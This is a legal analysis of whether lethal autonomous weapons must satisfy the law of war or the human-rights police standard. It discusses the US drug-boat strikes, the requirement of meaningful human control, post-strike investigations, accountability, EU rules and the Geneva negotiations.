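When a state owes someone the right to life, whether it may kill him depends largely on whether he is fighting in an armed conflict. Governments that kill suspected terrorists abroad usually say they are at war or acting in self-defence, and UN human rights experts have often replied that the police standard applied. The dispute matters for autonomous weapons because the people who write a target profile need to know which standard it must meet.

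### The rules side by side

The law of war and human rights law differ on almost every point that arises when a state attacks a suspected member of an armed group.

| | Law of war | Human rights law outside war |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be a target | Enemy fighters at any time, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting | Only a person who poses an imminent threat |
| Necessity | The attack must serve a military purpose | Nothing milder would stop the threat |
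| Proportionality | Weighs harm to civilians against the military gain, and ignores harm to the target | Weighs harm to the target as well |
| Warning and capture | No warning to fighters, but soldiers must accept a surrender | Warn if possible, and arrest if possible |
| Bystanders | Their deaths may be lawful if not excessive | The state must direct force only at the attacker and plan to spare everyone else |
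| Disclosure | No general duty to publish the criteria for attacks | The state must report and investigate each death |

Members of armed groups rarely wear uniforms, so it can be hard to decide who is a fighter. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, only members with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the fighting, count as fighters. The group's cooks, fundraisers and preachers remain civilians. The US Defense Department's law of war manual is broader and also lets forces attack people who formally belong to the group.

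Lawyers also disagree about how far the law of war requires capture. The ICRC thinks soldiers should not kill a fighter whom they could clearly arrest without risk to themselves, but many military lawyers reject this. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court took a middle course in a case about the targeted killing of Palestinian militants. It held that Israel was in an armed conflict, but that the army may not kill a civilian who takes part in it if a less harmful means, such as arrest, is available. It also required an independent investigation after each strike. The court's rule on arrest is close to the one that binds police, but the army does not have to show that the target was about to attack anyone.

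The rules on bystanders differ just as sharply. An army commander may attack a bomb-maker's workshop knowing that the blast will probably kill a neighbour, if the military gain is large enough. Police may not weigh a bystander's life against military gain. They may put bystanders at some risk, as the European Court accepted when Russian forces used gas in the Moscow theatre siege, but only to protect people from an imminent threat.

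### What paragraph 64 requires

In paragraph 64 of General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee calls human rights law and the law of war "complementary, not mutually exclusive". It says that lethal force consistent with the law of war "and other applicable international law norms is, in general, not arbitrary". It adds that attacks that break the law of war by endangering civilians also violate article 6.

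The words "in general" leave room for exceptions. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018) shows that members intended this. Shany explained that an attack that broke the rules on precaution or proportionality would automatically be an arbitrary killing, but that an attack that complied with them would not always satisfy human rights law. Nobody at the meeting gave an example, but a plausible one is an attack on a sleeping fighter whom a patrol could arrest, in a town that the army firmly controls.

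Committee members argued longest about secrecy. Under the draft, states should disclose their criteria for attacks "subject to compelling security considerations". Several governments had objected that an army cannot explain each targeting decision in a large battle. Shany said the Committee had been thinking of isolated attacks by states, and suggested replacing the security exception with the broader phrase "where possible". Sarah Cleveland and Mauro Politi thought this would give governments too much freedom, and Christof Heyns called it too subjective. Politi also warned that the new phrase would exclude autonomous weapons controlled by artificial intelligence from the paragraph. He presumably meant that a state could say it was impossible to disclose how such a weapon picks its targets.

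Members settled on Cleveland's wording that states "should, in general, disclose" the criteria. The disclosure should cover the legal basis for specific attacks, how the state identifies its targets, and whether it considered less harmful alternatives. A state using an autonomous weapon identifies targets largely through the target profile and the data behind it, so to follow the paragraph it would have to publish at least an outline of both. But the paragraph is a recommendation, and "in general" allows exceptions here too.

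### A man alone on a road

Suppose an autonomous drone patrols a desert region where an armed group is active. Its software recognises members of the group from their vehicles, routes, phones and the people they meet. It identifies a man driving alone in a pickup truck as a member and kills him with a missile.

If the state is fighting an armed conflict against the group there, the strike may well be lawful. The man's own death does not count in the proportionality calculation, and nobody else is on the road. The drone does not have to warn him or give anyone a chance to arrest him. His status is harder to establish, because a profile built on phones and meetings could easily pick out the group's accountant or a fighter's brother, and an army must do everything feasible to check that its target is not a civilian. The drone must also be able to recognise surrender if the man stops and gets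 out with his hands up. The state could defend the strike if it had solved these problems.

Outside armed conflict, the same strike violates the right to life even if the software was right about him. He was driving and threatened nobody at that moment. Police could have put up a roadblock, followed him home or asked the local authorities to arrest him. If none of that was feasible and he posed no imminent threat, the state would have had to let him go, as the European Court said of the two Bulgarian conscripts. The seven people in the Bogotá house were also suspected members of an armed group, and the Committee held that suspicion did not justify shooting them.

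Suppose the drone attacks 100 drivers, of whom 95 are fighters, and two of the fighters are on their way to an attack that nothing else could stop. Under the law of war, 95 of the strikes hit lawful targets, and only the other five are in dispute. Under human rights law, at most two of the 100 could be lawful. If the software never mistook a civilian for a fighter, all 100 strikes would hit lawful targets under the law of war, but about 98 would still be unlawful under human rights law. Better recognition does not help because the software identifies fighters, and human rights law permits killing them only when nothing else could stop an attack.

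A strike might meet the police standard if the truck was full of explosives and ten minutes from a crowded market, with no police in between, because it could then be necessary to save lives. To act alone, the drone would have to recognise the bomb, work out where the truck was going and establish that nothing else could stop it. The man's membership of a group would be at most a clue. Making these judgments is much harder than matching phones and vehicles, and a human operator would probably have ten minutes to decide.

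The drone also cannot detect which body of law applies. The same road might lie in a war zone in March and in a country at peace by September, and the drone's cameras would not show the change. Someone with authority has to decide which law applies and switch the system off when that changes.

### When violence becomes an armed conflict

The standard definition of armed conflict comes from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of atrocities in north-western Bosnia, argued that the tribunal could not try him because there had been no active fighting in his district at the time. In 1995 the appeal judges held that an armed conflict exists when states use force against each other, or when there is "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. They also held that the law of war then applies across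 the whole territory of the warring states or, in an internal conflict, across all the territory that a party controls, even where nobody is fighting.

Very little violence between states is enough to start an international armed conflict. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, argued in *Human rights situation in extraterritorial security operations* (2026) that the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026 started one, although the operation was limited and the United States called it law enforcement.

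The threshold is higher for fighting with an armed group. In its 1997 Tadić judgment, the tribunal used the intensity of the violence and the organisation of the parties to distinguish armed conflict from banditry, short-lived uprisings and terrorism. Later trials identified signs of each, none of them essential. Signs of intensity include more frequent and serious clashes, military weapons, many casualties, civilians fleeing, besieged towns, and attention from the UN Security Council. Signs of organisation include a command structure, a headquarters, control of territory, and the ability to recruit and train fighters, plan operations and negotiate a ceasefire.

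Whether an armed conflict exists depends on the facts, so a government cannot make the law of war apply by declaring war on a gang. A group's motive is not strictly relevant either. Saul accepts that a criminal organisation could in principle be a party to an armed conflict, and that an armed group can also traffic drugs, as the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) did.

Governments have reasons to say that the threshold for armed conflict has been met. Their forces can then kill people for belonging to the other side, without waiting for a threat or trying to arrest them, and can defend some bystander deaths. Soldiers are also less likely to face murder charges. But a government may also have reasons to deny that there is a war. The United Kingdom treated the IRA as criminals, partly because calling the violence a war would have given the group some legitimacy. So in *McCann*, the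 European Court judged the Gibraltar shootings by ordinary peacetime rules.

Courts can check such a claim, as Ecuador's Constitutional Court has done. In January 2024 Ecuador's president declared an internal armed conflict against 22 criminal groups and ordered the armed forces to "neutralize" them. According to Saul, the Court has repeatedly found that the facts did not support the declaration. The Court said that serious criminal violence differs from intense military hostilities, and that the groups lacked features such as a command structure, uniforms and territorial control. It also refused to combine the violence of all 22 groups, because they were not acting together.

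Haiti's government has a more plausible claim than Ecuador's to be in an armed conflict, because gangs hold most of the capital and regularly fight the security forces. If that claim is right, drone operators there could lawfully attack gang members who do the fighting, but not everyone who lives or works under a gang's control.

### A war that follows the fighters

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States said that it was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda wherever its members were. It later said that the conflict also included the Taliban and "associated forces". The US Supreme Court gave this position some support in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), when it held that at least the minimum protections of the law of war applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda.

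The best argument for a conflict without borders is that the enemy operates across them. Al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and its leaders planned attacks from several countries. If crossing a border protected commanders from attack, they would have an incentive to direct the fighting from abroad. Some also hide in places where no police are able to arrest them. Supporters can add that the Tadić judges applied the law of war well away from the front line.

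That last point is weaker than it looks, because the judges limited the law of war in an internal conflict to territory that one of the parties controls, so it normally doesn't apply to a man in a third country. The ICRC has rejected the idea of a single global conflict, and thinks that the rules for policing generally protect a fighter who moves to a country that is not at war. Otherwise every city he passed through could become a battlefield, where killing bystanders could be lawful as incidental harm. Groups that share a name may also have separate commanders and aims, and their attacks should then probably not count as one campaign, just as the Ecuadorian court refused to combine the violence of 22 gangs.

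In his 2013 report to the UN General Assembly on armed drones, Heyns rejected a common argument for avoiding the police standard. He wrote that outside armed conflict, a person's past role in planning attacks does not make him a lawful target without evidence of a specific and immediate attack. This is the better view of the law, though it means that a state may have to leave a dangerous man alone until he acts or someone can arrest him. Police already work under the same limit with dangerous criminals at home.

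The argument that a strike is part of a war is much stronger where the state carrying it out takes part in real local fighting. American forces have helped the Somali government, with its consent, against al-Shabaab, an armed group that holds territory and attacks army bases. Strikes on al-Shabaab's fighters there do not depend on the theory of a global war, which matters mostly for strikes in countries with little or no fighting.

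### Self-defence as a separate ground

Governments also rely on article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. A state might claim that this right justifies a killing even where there is no armed conflict and the police standard is not met.

The use of self-defence against armed groups has serious support. The Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in resolutions after the September 2001 attacks, and the United States and several other governments hold that a state may strike a group in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Saul takes a narrower view, based on the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. He thinks that to justify self-defence, an attack must come from a state or a group that a state has sent, and must be as grave as an attack by regular forces. Many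 governments would reject his requirement that a state be involved, but the gravity requirement has wider support.

Even where article 51 applies, it only justifies the attack with respect to the rights of the country whose territory the missile entered. The person targeted has a separate right to life under the Covenant. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, wrote in 2001 that self-defence does not excuse breaches of the law of war or of human rights that states may never suspend, including the right to life. A state under heavy attack will usually be in an armed conflict, so its soldiers can rely on the law of war. The state needs self-defence as a separate legal basis for killing only when the violence is too slight to be an armed conflict, which is when the police standard seems most suitable.

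The drafting of paragraph 70 fits this reading. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's record, Canada wanted the paragraph deleted, the British and American governments said the Committee was exceeding its mandate by discussing the lawfulness of war, and France complained that the draft was too broad because it ignored self-defence. The Committee still adopted a rule that any state that commits aggression violates article 6 when people die as a result, even if its soldiers obey the law of war. A state with a valid claim of self-defence does not violate article 6 on that ground, but the killing must still satisfy either the law of war or the police standard.

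Agnès Callamard, Heyns's successor as special rapporteur on killings, took a similar approach in 2020 to the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani at Baghdad airport that January. She said that a strike must satisfy every body of law that applies to it, and she found this one unlawful because the United States had not shown that Soleimani was planning an imminent attack that made killing him necessary. American officials have used a looser idea of imminence. In a Justice Department paper leaked in 2013, government lawyers wrote that an imminent threat does not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Under that definition, membership of a hostile group comes close to counting as an imminent threat, and the difference between the two sets of rules almost disappears.

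Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, Saul's predecessor, warned the UN Human Rights Council in 2023 that technologies governments introduce as exceptional counterterrorism measures tend to become routine. The legal arguments for targeted killing have expanded in a similar way, from the people responsible for the September 2001 attacks to people whom the United States accuses of smuggling drugs.

### The strikes on alleged drug boats

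On 25 July 2025 President Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups that his government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered strikes on suspected drug boats, and the first strike followed on 2 September, according to a federal judge's summary in *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026). Three days later the Justice Department finished its memorandum on the legal authority for the operations.

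The campaign began in the Caribbean and later spread to the eastern Pacific. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) counted the 30 November 2026 attack as the 73rd the military had disclosed. A strike on 5 December that killed two people brought the total to 74, and CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) puts the death toll at at least 248. Counts differ slightly between news agencies.

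The government has made both of the usual claims. The news site CounterVortex reports that Trump has called the strikes part of an "armed conflict" with the cartels. According to JURIST's *UN rights experts see potential war crimes in US strikes on vessels*, the administration has also called them self-defence because it says countries in the region are unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. Hegseth wrote that the traffickers had killed more Americans than al-Qaeda and that "they will be treated the same". The detailed reasoning is in the secret memorandum, so critics have been able to respond only to public statements.

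The claim of armed conflict fails both parts of the Tadić test on the public evidence. Saul points out that the groups are not systematically using military violence against the United States and lack nearly all the marks of an armed force. He also argues that intensity requires sufficient military violence from both sides, so the United States cannot meet the test by pointing to its own 74 air strikes and the 248 deaths they caused. If one side's attacks were enough, any government could create an armed conflict by bombing the people it wanted to treat as enemies.

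The self-defence claim depends on treating drug deaths as an armed attack. Hegseth's comparison has some merit, because overdoses kill far more Americans each year than the September 2001 attacks did. But a death from drugs follows choices by dealers and users long after the boat has landed, and Saul considers it too remote to count as an imminent threat from the crew. The government can also use policing and public health measures to prevent such deaths.

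Without a war, the police standard applies, and the strikes fail it. The United States has not claimed that anyone aboard was about to kill someone. It has not tried to stop and board the boats it attacked, although international law lets a state board a vessel that has no nationality, or a foreign one if its home country agrees. Under the customary law of the sea, a patrol should first signal a ship to stop, then fire across its bows, and use force against it only as a last resort, while making every effort not to endanger life. Saul notes that the US Secretary of State said US forces could have intercepted a boat but destroyed it to deter other traffickers. That statement comes close to admitting that killing the crew was unnecessary, and article 6 does not allow a state to kill people to deter others.

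The strikes could still be unlawful if there were an armed conflict. Someone who carries cocaine for money is not directly harming an enemy's military operations, so the smugglers would normally remain civilians. The United States has long held that it may attack businesses that sustain an enemy's war effort, but few states accept this view, and it would justify attacking a cargo more easily than a crew. Even the law of war requires an attacker to verify that the people it targets are lawful targets, but Hegseth's order reportedly did not require the military to positively identify any individual before an attack.

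The law of war also protects people who are shipwrecked and no longer fighting. The White House acknowledged in December 2025 that an admiral had ordered a second strike on the first boat, and press reports said it killed two men who had survived the initial strike. If the men were clinging to the wreckage, as the reports said, killing them would have been unlawful in war as well as in peace.

UN experts have condemned the campaign from the start. After the first two boats, they said that the military had acted without sufficient evidence that killing was necessary, according to JURIST's *UN experts say US strike on vessel violated right to life*. *US Drug Boat Attacks Violate International Human Rights Law* reproduces a statement in which Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged the United States to intercept boats and detain suspects under criminal law. A year after the first strike,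 Saul, Tidball-Binz and colleagues (2026) demanded an end to what they called systematic killings in *United States*. *UN Report Finds US Boat Strikes Violate International Law* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Saul then went further in a briefing note, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the killings were crimes against humanity, though neither this finding nor the earlier statements bind the United States.

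The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held a hearing on 13 March 2026, which ACLU's *United Nations Special Rapporteur Ben Saul Remarks to March 2026 Hearing* (2026) calls the first of its kind on the strikes. The Commission does not appear to have decided whether the strikes were lawful. Its ruling in *Alejandre*, on the planes that Cuba shot down, would make it difficult to hold that the United States had no duty to respect the right to life of the crews it targeted.

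No US court appears to have ruled on that question either. The main ruling so far concerns secrecy. The ACLU and other groups sued for the Justice Department memorandum, and on 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected claims that it was protected as internal deliberation or attorney-client advice (ABC News, *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes*, 2026). He found that the Pentagon had treated the memorandum as its "effective law and policy" on the strikes (quoted in ACLU, *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*, 2026). The government may still be able to withhold it as confidential advice to the president. Engelmayer ordered officials to show him who had received it, and on 27 October he refused to withdraw that order. Members of Congress have seen the memorandum, but the public has not, so the government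 has not met the Committee's recommendation in paragraph 64 to disclose the legal basis for specific attacks.

### How the military chose the boats

No public report shows that software chose any of the boats without a human decision. Officials say intelligence identified them, and Good Morning America reported that Hegseth described one boat as "known by our intelligence to be involved in illicit narcotics smuggling". The campaign is therefore evidence of how a government draws the line between policing and war, not of how autonomous weapons are used.

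The military's published descriptions of the boats it strikes would be easy to turn into a target profile. Southern Command, which runs the operations, described the boat it hit on 30 November as a "go-fast vessel" on established trafficking routes. A drone could recognise a boat's shape, speed and course far more reliably than it could judge whether someone aboard was about to kill. An autonomous system with that profile would have the same legal flaw as the mines on the inner-German border, because it would respond to where people were going and not to any danger they posed.

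Letting software select which boats to strike would also put innocent crews at risk, since fishing boats use the same waters as smugglers. In November 2026, 17 Ecuadorian fishermen sued the United States, alleging that an American drone had destroyed their boat in international waters and injured crew members, according to ABC News' *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over drone strike* (2026). No court has yet ruled on their claims. The government has not published how it chooses boats now, so outsiders might not find out if it later let software do so.

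## What a state must do before and after use, and what a treaty would add

A government that wanted to use an autonomous weapon lawfully in policing would have legal duties long before anyone was in danger and after someone was hurt. Courts have already imposed most of these duties in cases about human shooters. No court has applied them to a weapon that selects its own targets, so the duties for machines are inferences, some better supported than others.

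| | What human rights bodies require for human shooters | What this implies for an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Published rules that allow lethal force only against a threat | Rules on who may switch the weapon on, where, and against what conduct |
| Planning | An operation designed to avoid deaths, with suitable weapons | Limits on place, time and targets, and a milder option at hand |
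| Training | Officers who can judge whether firing is necessary | Trained operators and tested software |
| Decision | No separate rule, because a person always decided | Disputed |
| Investigation | An independent inquiry into deaths | The same, with access to the software and its records |

### Before use

A police officer's legal powers can be fairly general because she applies them with judgment. Software needs exact conditions, and if the legislature does not set them, the supplier's engineers will. The European Court has criticised gaps in the rules for much simpler weapons. In *Abdullah Yaşa and Others v. Turkey* (2013), police had hit a 13-year-old boy in the face with a tear-gas grenade at a demonstration, and the Court objected that Turkish law did not regulate how such grenades were fired. A law on autonomous weapons would at least have to specify who may authorise one, in what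 kind of emergency, and what conduct the weapon may respond to. Heyns's 2014 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* called for a concerted effort to bring national laws on police force into line with international standards. Some states would therefore be adding these rules to laws that are already defective for human officers.

The state should also have lawyers review the weapon. A review under article 36 of the First Additional Protocol checks a weapon against every international rule that binds the state, including human rights treaties. But the article covers weapons of warfare, so a city police force could buy a drone that nobody had reviewed. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS recommended that states conduct legal reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, asked states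 to delete those words because it wanted the recommendations to become legal rules.

Testing is the machine's equivalent of training. In *Nachova*, as Akkuş notes, the European Court said that training must teach military police to respect human life as a fundamental value, as well as the wording of their regulations. Software cannot learn respect in that sense, so the state would have to show by experiment that it does not fire at harmless people. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The building with one gunman among 300 people called for an error rate of about one in 30,000, which would take some 90,000 trials without a mistake to prove. The festival called for one in five million, or 15 million trials. Recorded and simulated scenes might supply 90,000 trials, but hardly 15 million. The state would also have to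 repeat much of the testing after any software update that changed how the system recognises threats.

The duty to plan covers the choice of weapon. In *Güleç v. Turkey* (1998), the Court found it unacceptable that gendarmes who fired a machine gun at a demonstration had no shields, water cannon or tear gas. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), it condemned the use of heavy aerial bombs on a Chechen village. A police force with an armed drone but no negotiators would be in a similar position to the Turkish gendarmes.

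The Geneva draft's limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of times the weapon may engage would also suit police. The limit on engagements is especially useful. If police know there is one gunman, the weapon should have permission to fire at only one person before it needs a new order. It might still shoot the wrong person, but a faulty program could not go on to shoot others. Shany (2024), in *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?*, suggests that armies could set machines to fire only after the other side has fired, or to check twice before firing, because a machine need not protect itself. Police could adopt both rules, except that waiting for the first shot makes no sense when the gunman is aiming at someone else.

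### During use: meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the proposed standard that people must understand a weapon, decide on its use of force and be able to stop it.

An operator needs to know, for example, that the system mistakes power drills for pistols in poor light and whether there are builders on the third floor, but not how a neural network works. In 2024 the campaign group Article 36 named the lack of a clear requirement of this kind as a main shortcoming of the Geneva text, in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*. The December 2025 draft partly addressed the criticism by recommending tests, guidance and training so that people understand what the weapon can and cannot do. For police the requirement follows fairly directly from *McCann*, because nobody can plan an operation to avoid deaths without knowing how the weapon will behave.

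It is much less clear what the person has to decide. She might approve each shot, which would make the weapon remotely controlled. She might choose one man as the target and let the machine decide when to fire, or authorise it to fire at anyone shooting in one corridor. The Geneva Academy takes the strictest view, requiring that people remain "constantly and actively (personally) engaged in every individual application of force". Gomes Beirão and Wouters, who quote this requirement, observe that it essentially rules out fully autonomous weapons. The Geneva draft calls only for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which a weapon that chooses among targets could satisfy. People who agree that humans must keep control may therefore disagree about whether that requirement regulates these weapons or bans them.

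A supervisor needs enough time to stop a weapon before it fires. If a drone fires half a second after it recognises a gun, its supervisor can prevent only later shots. An officer watching ten drones that each flag one person a minute has six seconds for each alert. Gomes Beirão and Wouters warn that people in this position tend to approve whatever the machine proposes, and say that states must provide enough staff as well as training. The safest rule for police would be that the weapon cannot fire if its radio link fails, since nobody could then stop it. But that rule would remove much of the reason for buying the weapon, because working without a link is one of the few advantages autonomy has over remote control.

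No treaty yet requires meaningful human control. The African Commission and the Human Rights Committee have used the idea only in general comments. When the Geneva group finished its report on 4 September 2026, Türkiye said the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia said a few days later that states should choose the forms of control themselves. The duty to plan already gives courts a basis for requiring police to understand a weapon and be able to stop it. A rule that a person must approve each shot would depend on the disputed arguments about dignity, discretion and arbitrary killing.

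### After use: records, investigation and remedy

Since *McCann*, the European Court has required an effective official investigation whenever state agents kill someone. The most detailed guide is the *Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death* (2016), a UN manual that Heyns helped to revise. Under it, an investigation must be prompt, thorough, independent, impartial and transparent. The authorities must begin without waiting for the family to complain, and must let the family take part. Investigators should examine the role of superiors and the policies behind the death, as well as whoever fired. The manual does not bind states by itself, but the Committee tells them to take it into account.

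After a machine has fired, the inquiry is entirely about the people behind it. Investigators would need the exact version of the software, the target profile, the sensor recordings, and a log of who switched the weapon on and what alerts they saw. A police force that updated the software the next morning without keeping a copy would have destroyed the most important evidence. If the software and recordings were preserved, investigators could run the recorded scene through the same program hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, which they cannot do with an officer's memory.

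They could do this only with the manufacturer's cooperation. Türkiye also stated in September that nothing in the Geneva report should require anyone to share source code or training data. An investigation is not independent if only the company's engineers can explain the shot. A police force can avoid this problem by refusing to buy a weapon unless the contract gives independent investigators full access.

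The Geneva draft sets a lower standard for investigations than human rights law does. It requires "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. An army could meet that standard by investigating itself, but human rights law does not allow a police force to investigate its own killings.

The Committee also expects states to disclose their findings to the family, and usually to the public, and to give victims full reparation, which includes preventing a repetition. A police force can suspend an officer after a bad shooting, but if a program was responsible, it would have to suspend every weapon that runs the program until somebody had found the cause.

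### Is there an accountability gap?

A state is responsible under the Covenant for its autonomous weapons, as it is for its officers' pistols, and the December draft rightly says that this responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. But convicting someone of a serious crime generally requires showing that they intended the harm or were at fault in causing it. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala all raised this "accountability gap" at UN consultations in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The organisation says it is hard to convict an operator for the unpredictable acts of a machine she could not understand, and hard to sue its developers.

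The gap in criminal responsibility is smaller than it first appears. An officer who sets a drone to kill his rival is guilty of murder, because the drone is only his weapon. A police chief who sends one to the festival, knowing that nearly everyone it flags will be harmless, could face a charge of manslaughter by gross negligence in many countries. The difficult case is a weapon that passes every reasonable test and then kills a girl holding a hairdryer, for a reason nobody foresaw. Perhaps nobody has committed a crime, but that can also happen when people shoot; for example, no officer was convicted of killing Jean Charles de Menezes.

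Autonomy worsens the familiar problem of deaths caused by several people's combined faults, each of which may be too small for a conviction. For example, an engineer may have left out a category of objects, a tester may have skipped the night-time trials, and a commander may have extended the area a little.

Command responsibility does not make a commander liable for a machine's wrongful use of force. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if he knew or should have known that forces under his control were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine cannot commit a crime, so there is no subordinate's crime for which to hold the commander liable. The Court also tries only genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, which do not include a single wrongful police shooting. A commander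 would normally be tried in a national court for his own negligence.

Some countries can convict the organisation instead. In 2007 a London jury found the Metropolitan Police guilty of a health and safety offence over the operation that killed de Menezes, and the court fined the force £175,000. The verdict concerned how the force ran the operation, and most faults with an autonomous weapon would also lie in how the operation was run. Many legal systems have no such offence, and a fine that taxpayers pay is a mild punishment for a death.

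The European Court might also require states to close part of the gap. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion had killed 39 people at a rubbish tip near Istanbul after experts warned the authorities. Two mayors received tiny suspended fines. The Court held that when officials know of a deadly risk and disregard it, a state may violate the right to life by failing to prosecute them for endangering lives. In *Ataykaya v. Turkey* (2014), an officer had killed a man with a tear-gas grenade, and investigators could not identify the shooter because he wore a balaclava. The Court held Turkey responsible for that failure. A state that chose a weapon knowing that investigators could never trace its shots to a human decision would be in a similar position.

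Victims may find it easier to sue a company than to see anyone convicted. US law often protects weapons makers under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which covers military suppliers that followed government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew of. The European Union is making such lawsuits easier. Its new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A family will have to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

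States, police forces and companies can all answer for a death that no individual decided on, so Stop Killer Robots (2026) goes too far in saying that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The campaign is right that an individual is easier to identify when someone had control. A legislature could make it an offence to authorise an autonomous weapon without the required tests, so that a prosecutor would not have to prove that the official foresaw the particular mistake.

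### Contractors and exporters

Under paragraph 15 of General Comment 36, a state that lets private parties use potentially lethal force remains responsible if they violate article 6. It must strictly limit their powers, supervise and train them, and give victims an effective remedy. These duties matter for autonomous weapons because the company that supplies one may also operate it. If a contractor in Haiti replaced its drone pilots with software, the government would still have these duties.

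The duty in paragraph 22 might require a state to stop a company on its territory from running targeting software for a foreign police force. The Arms Trade Treaty more specifically requires its parties to refuse to export the conventional arms it covers if there is an overriding risk that the buyer will use them for serious violations of human rights law. The treaty covers small arms, so it would probably apply to a drone with a built-in gun, but a Taser drone or separately sold targeting software could fall outside it.

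### The nearest binding rules on automated decisions

The European Union already has binding rules on automated decisions by police, although it did not write them with weapons in mind. Article 11 of its police data directive, which member states had to apply from May 2018, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him. National law may allow exceptions, but must then give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention. A person whom a drone has already shot cannot use that right, so it is hard to see how a member state could authorise the shooting under the exception. Video of an identifiable person is normally personal data, so a government would have a weak case for arguing that the directive does not cover a drone that never identifies its target. The directive does not apply to national security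 or to the armed forces' military operations.

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain police uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Police may not use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. They may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as preventing an imminent threat to life, and may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on its output. A drone that shot a wanted man solely because of a facial recognition match would almost certainly break that last rule.

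The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems include oversight by people who understand the system and can override and stop it, which is close to meaningful human control. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and border control. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that detect people at borders, so it should cover the software in a sentry gun there, but it does not clearly include a police system that looks only for someone firing a gun. The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and a government could try to claim this exemption for a border gun.

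Non-binding texts address killing more directly. Gomes Beirão and Wouters single out a 2021 recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, which states that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." They also describe a 2023 toolkit in which Interpol and a UN crime research institute advise police against highly autonomous systems because the systems' decisions can directly affect people's lives.

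### The Geneva talks

The December 2025 draft cannot simply be extended to police, because its rules depend on the categories of war. It prohibits autonomous weapons from attacking civilians. In peacetime everyone is a civilian, including a man who is shooting children in a school, so this rule would forbid even the force that human rights law most clearly allows. The draft's proportionality rule would be too permissive, because it ignores harm to the person the weapon aims at. The draft also limits the weapons to military objects, which do not exist as targets in police work.

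Several organisations have pressed the group to consider human rights law. Human Rights Watch (2025) told it that the chair's background paper discussed human control only as a means of complying with the law of war. In August 2026 the ICRC gave the group its warning about policing, and objected that the text no longer included the limit to military objects. In September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for references to human rights law and a ban on weapons that target people, but added that "these changes can wait for negotiations". The organisation evidently thought reopening the text would endanger it.

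The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. When the chair presented it a few days later, he described human judgement as a means of complying with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December draft had said "international law, in particular IHL". If the chair's phrase reflects the final wording, the text has lost one of the few phrases that left room for peacetime rules. Later in the meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

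At the review conference in November, governments disagreed mainly about whether a new text should be legally binding. The United States wanted a non-binding text, which states could revise easily and apply without ratification, and thought nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol, with a draft ready in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject, had proposed a draft protocol by 2028.

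The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist. The group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend whether it should be binding. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and must again reach consensus. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that the final document says the instrument should set out how the law of war applies to these weapons. Since the task as described concerns the law of war, the group has little reason to discuss police.

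States that want a treaty have another route within the same convention. Under article 8, a majority of the parties can require a negotiating conference open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). With 128 parties, a majority is 65. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 70 parties that supported negotiating on the basis of the group's text. But supporting negotiations in general is easier than forcing a conference against the wishes of the United States and Russia, and a protocol binds only the states that join it.

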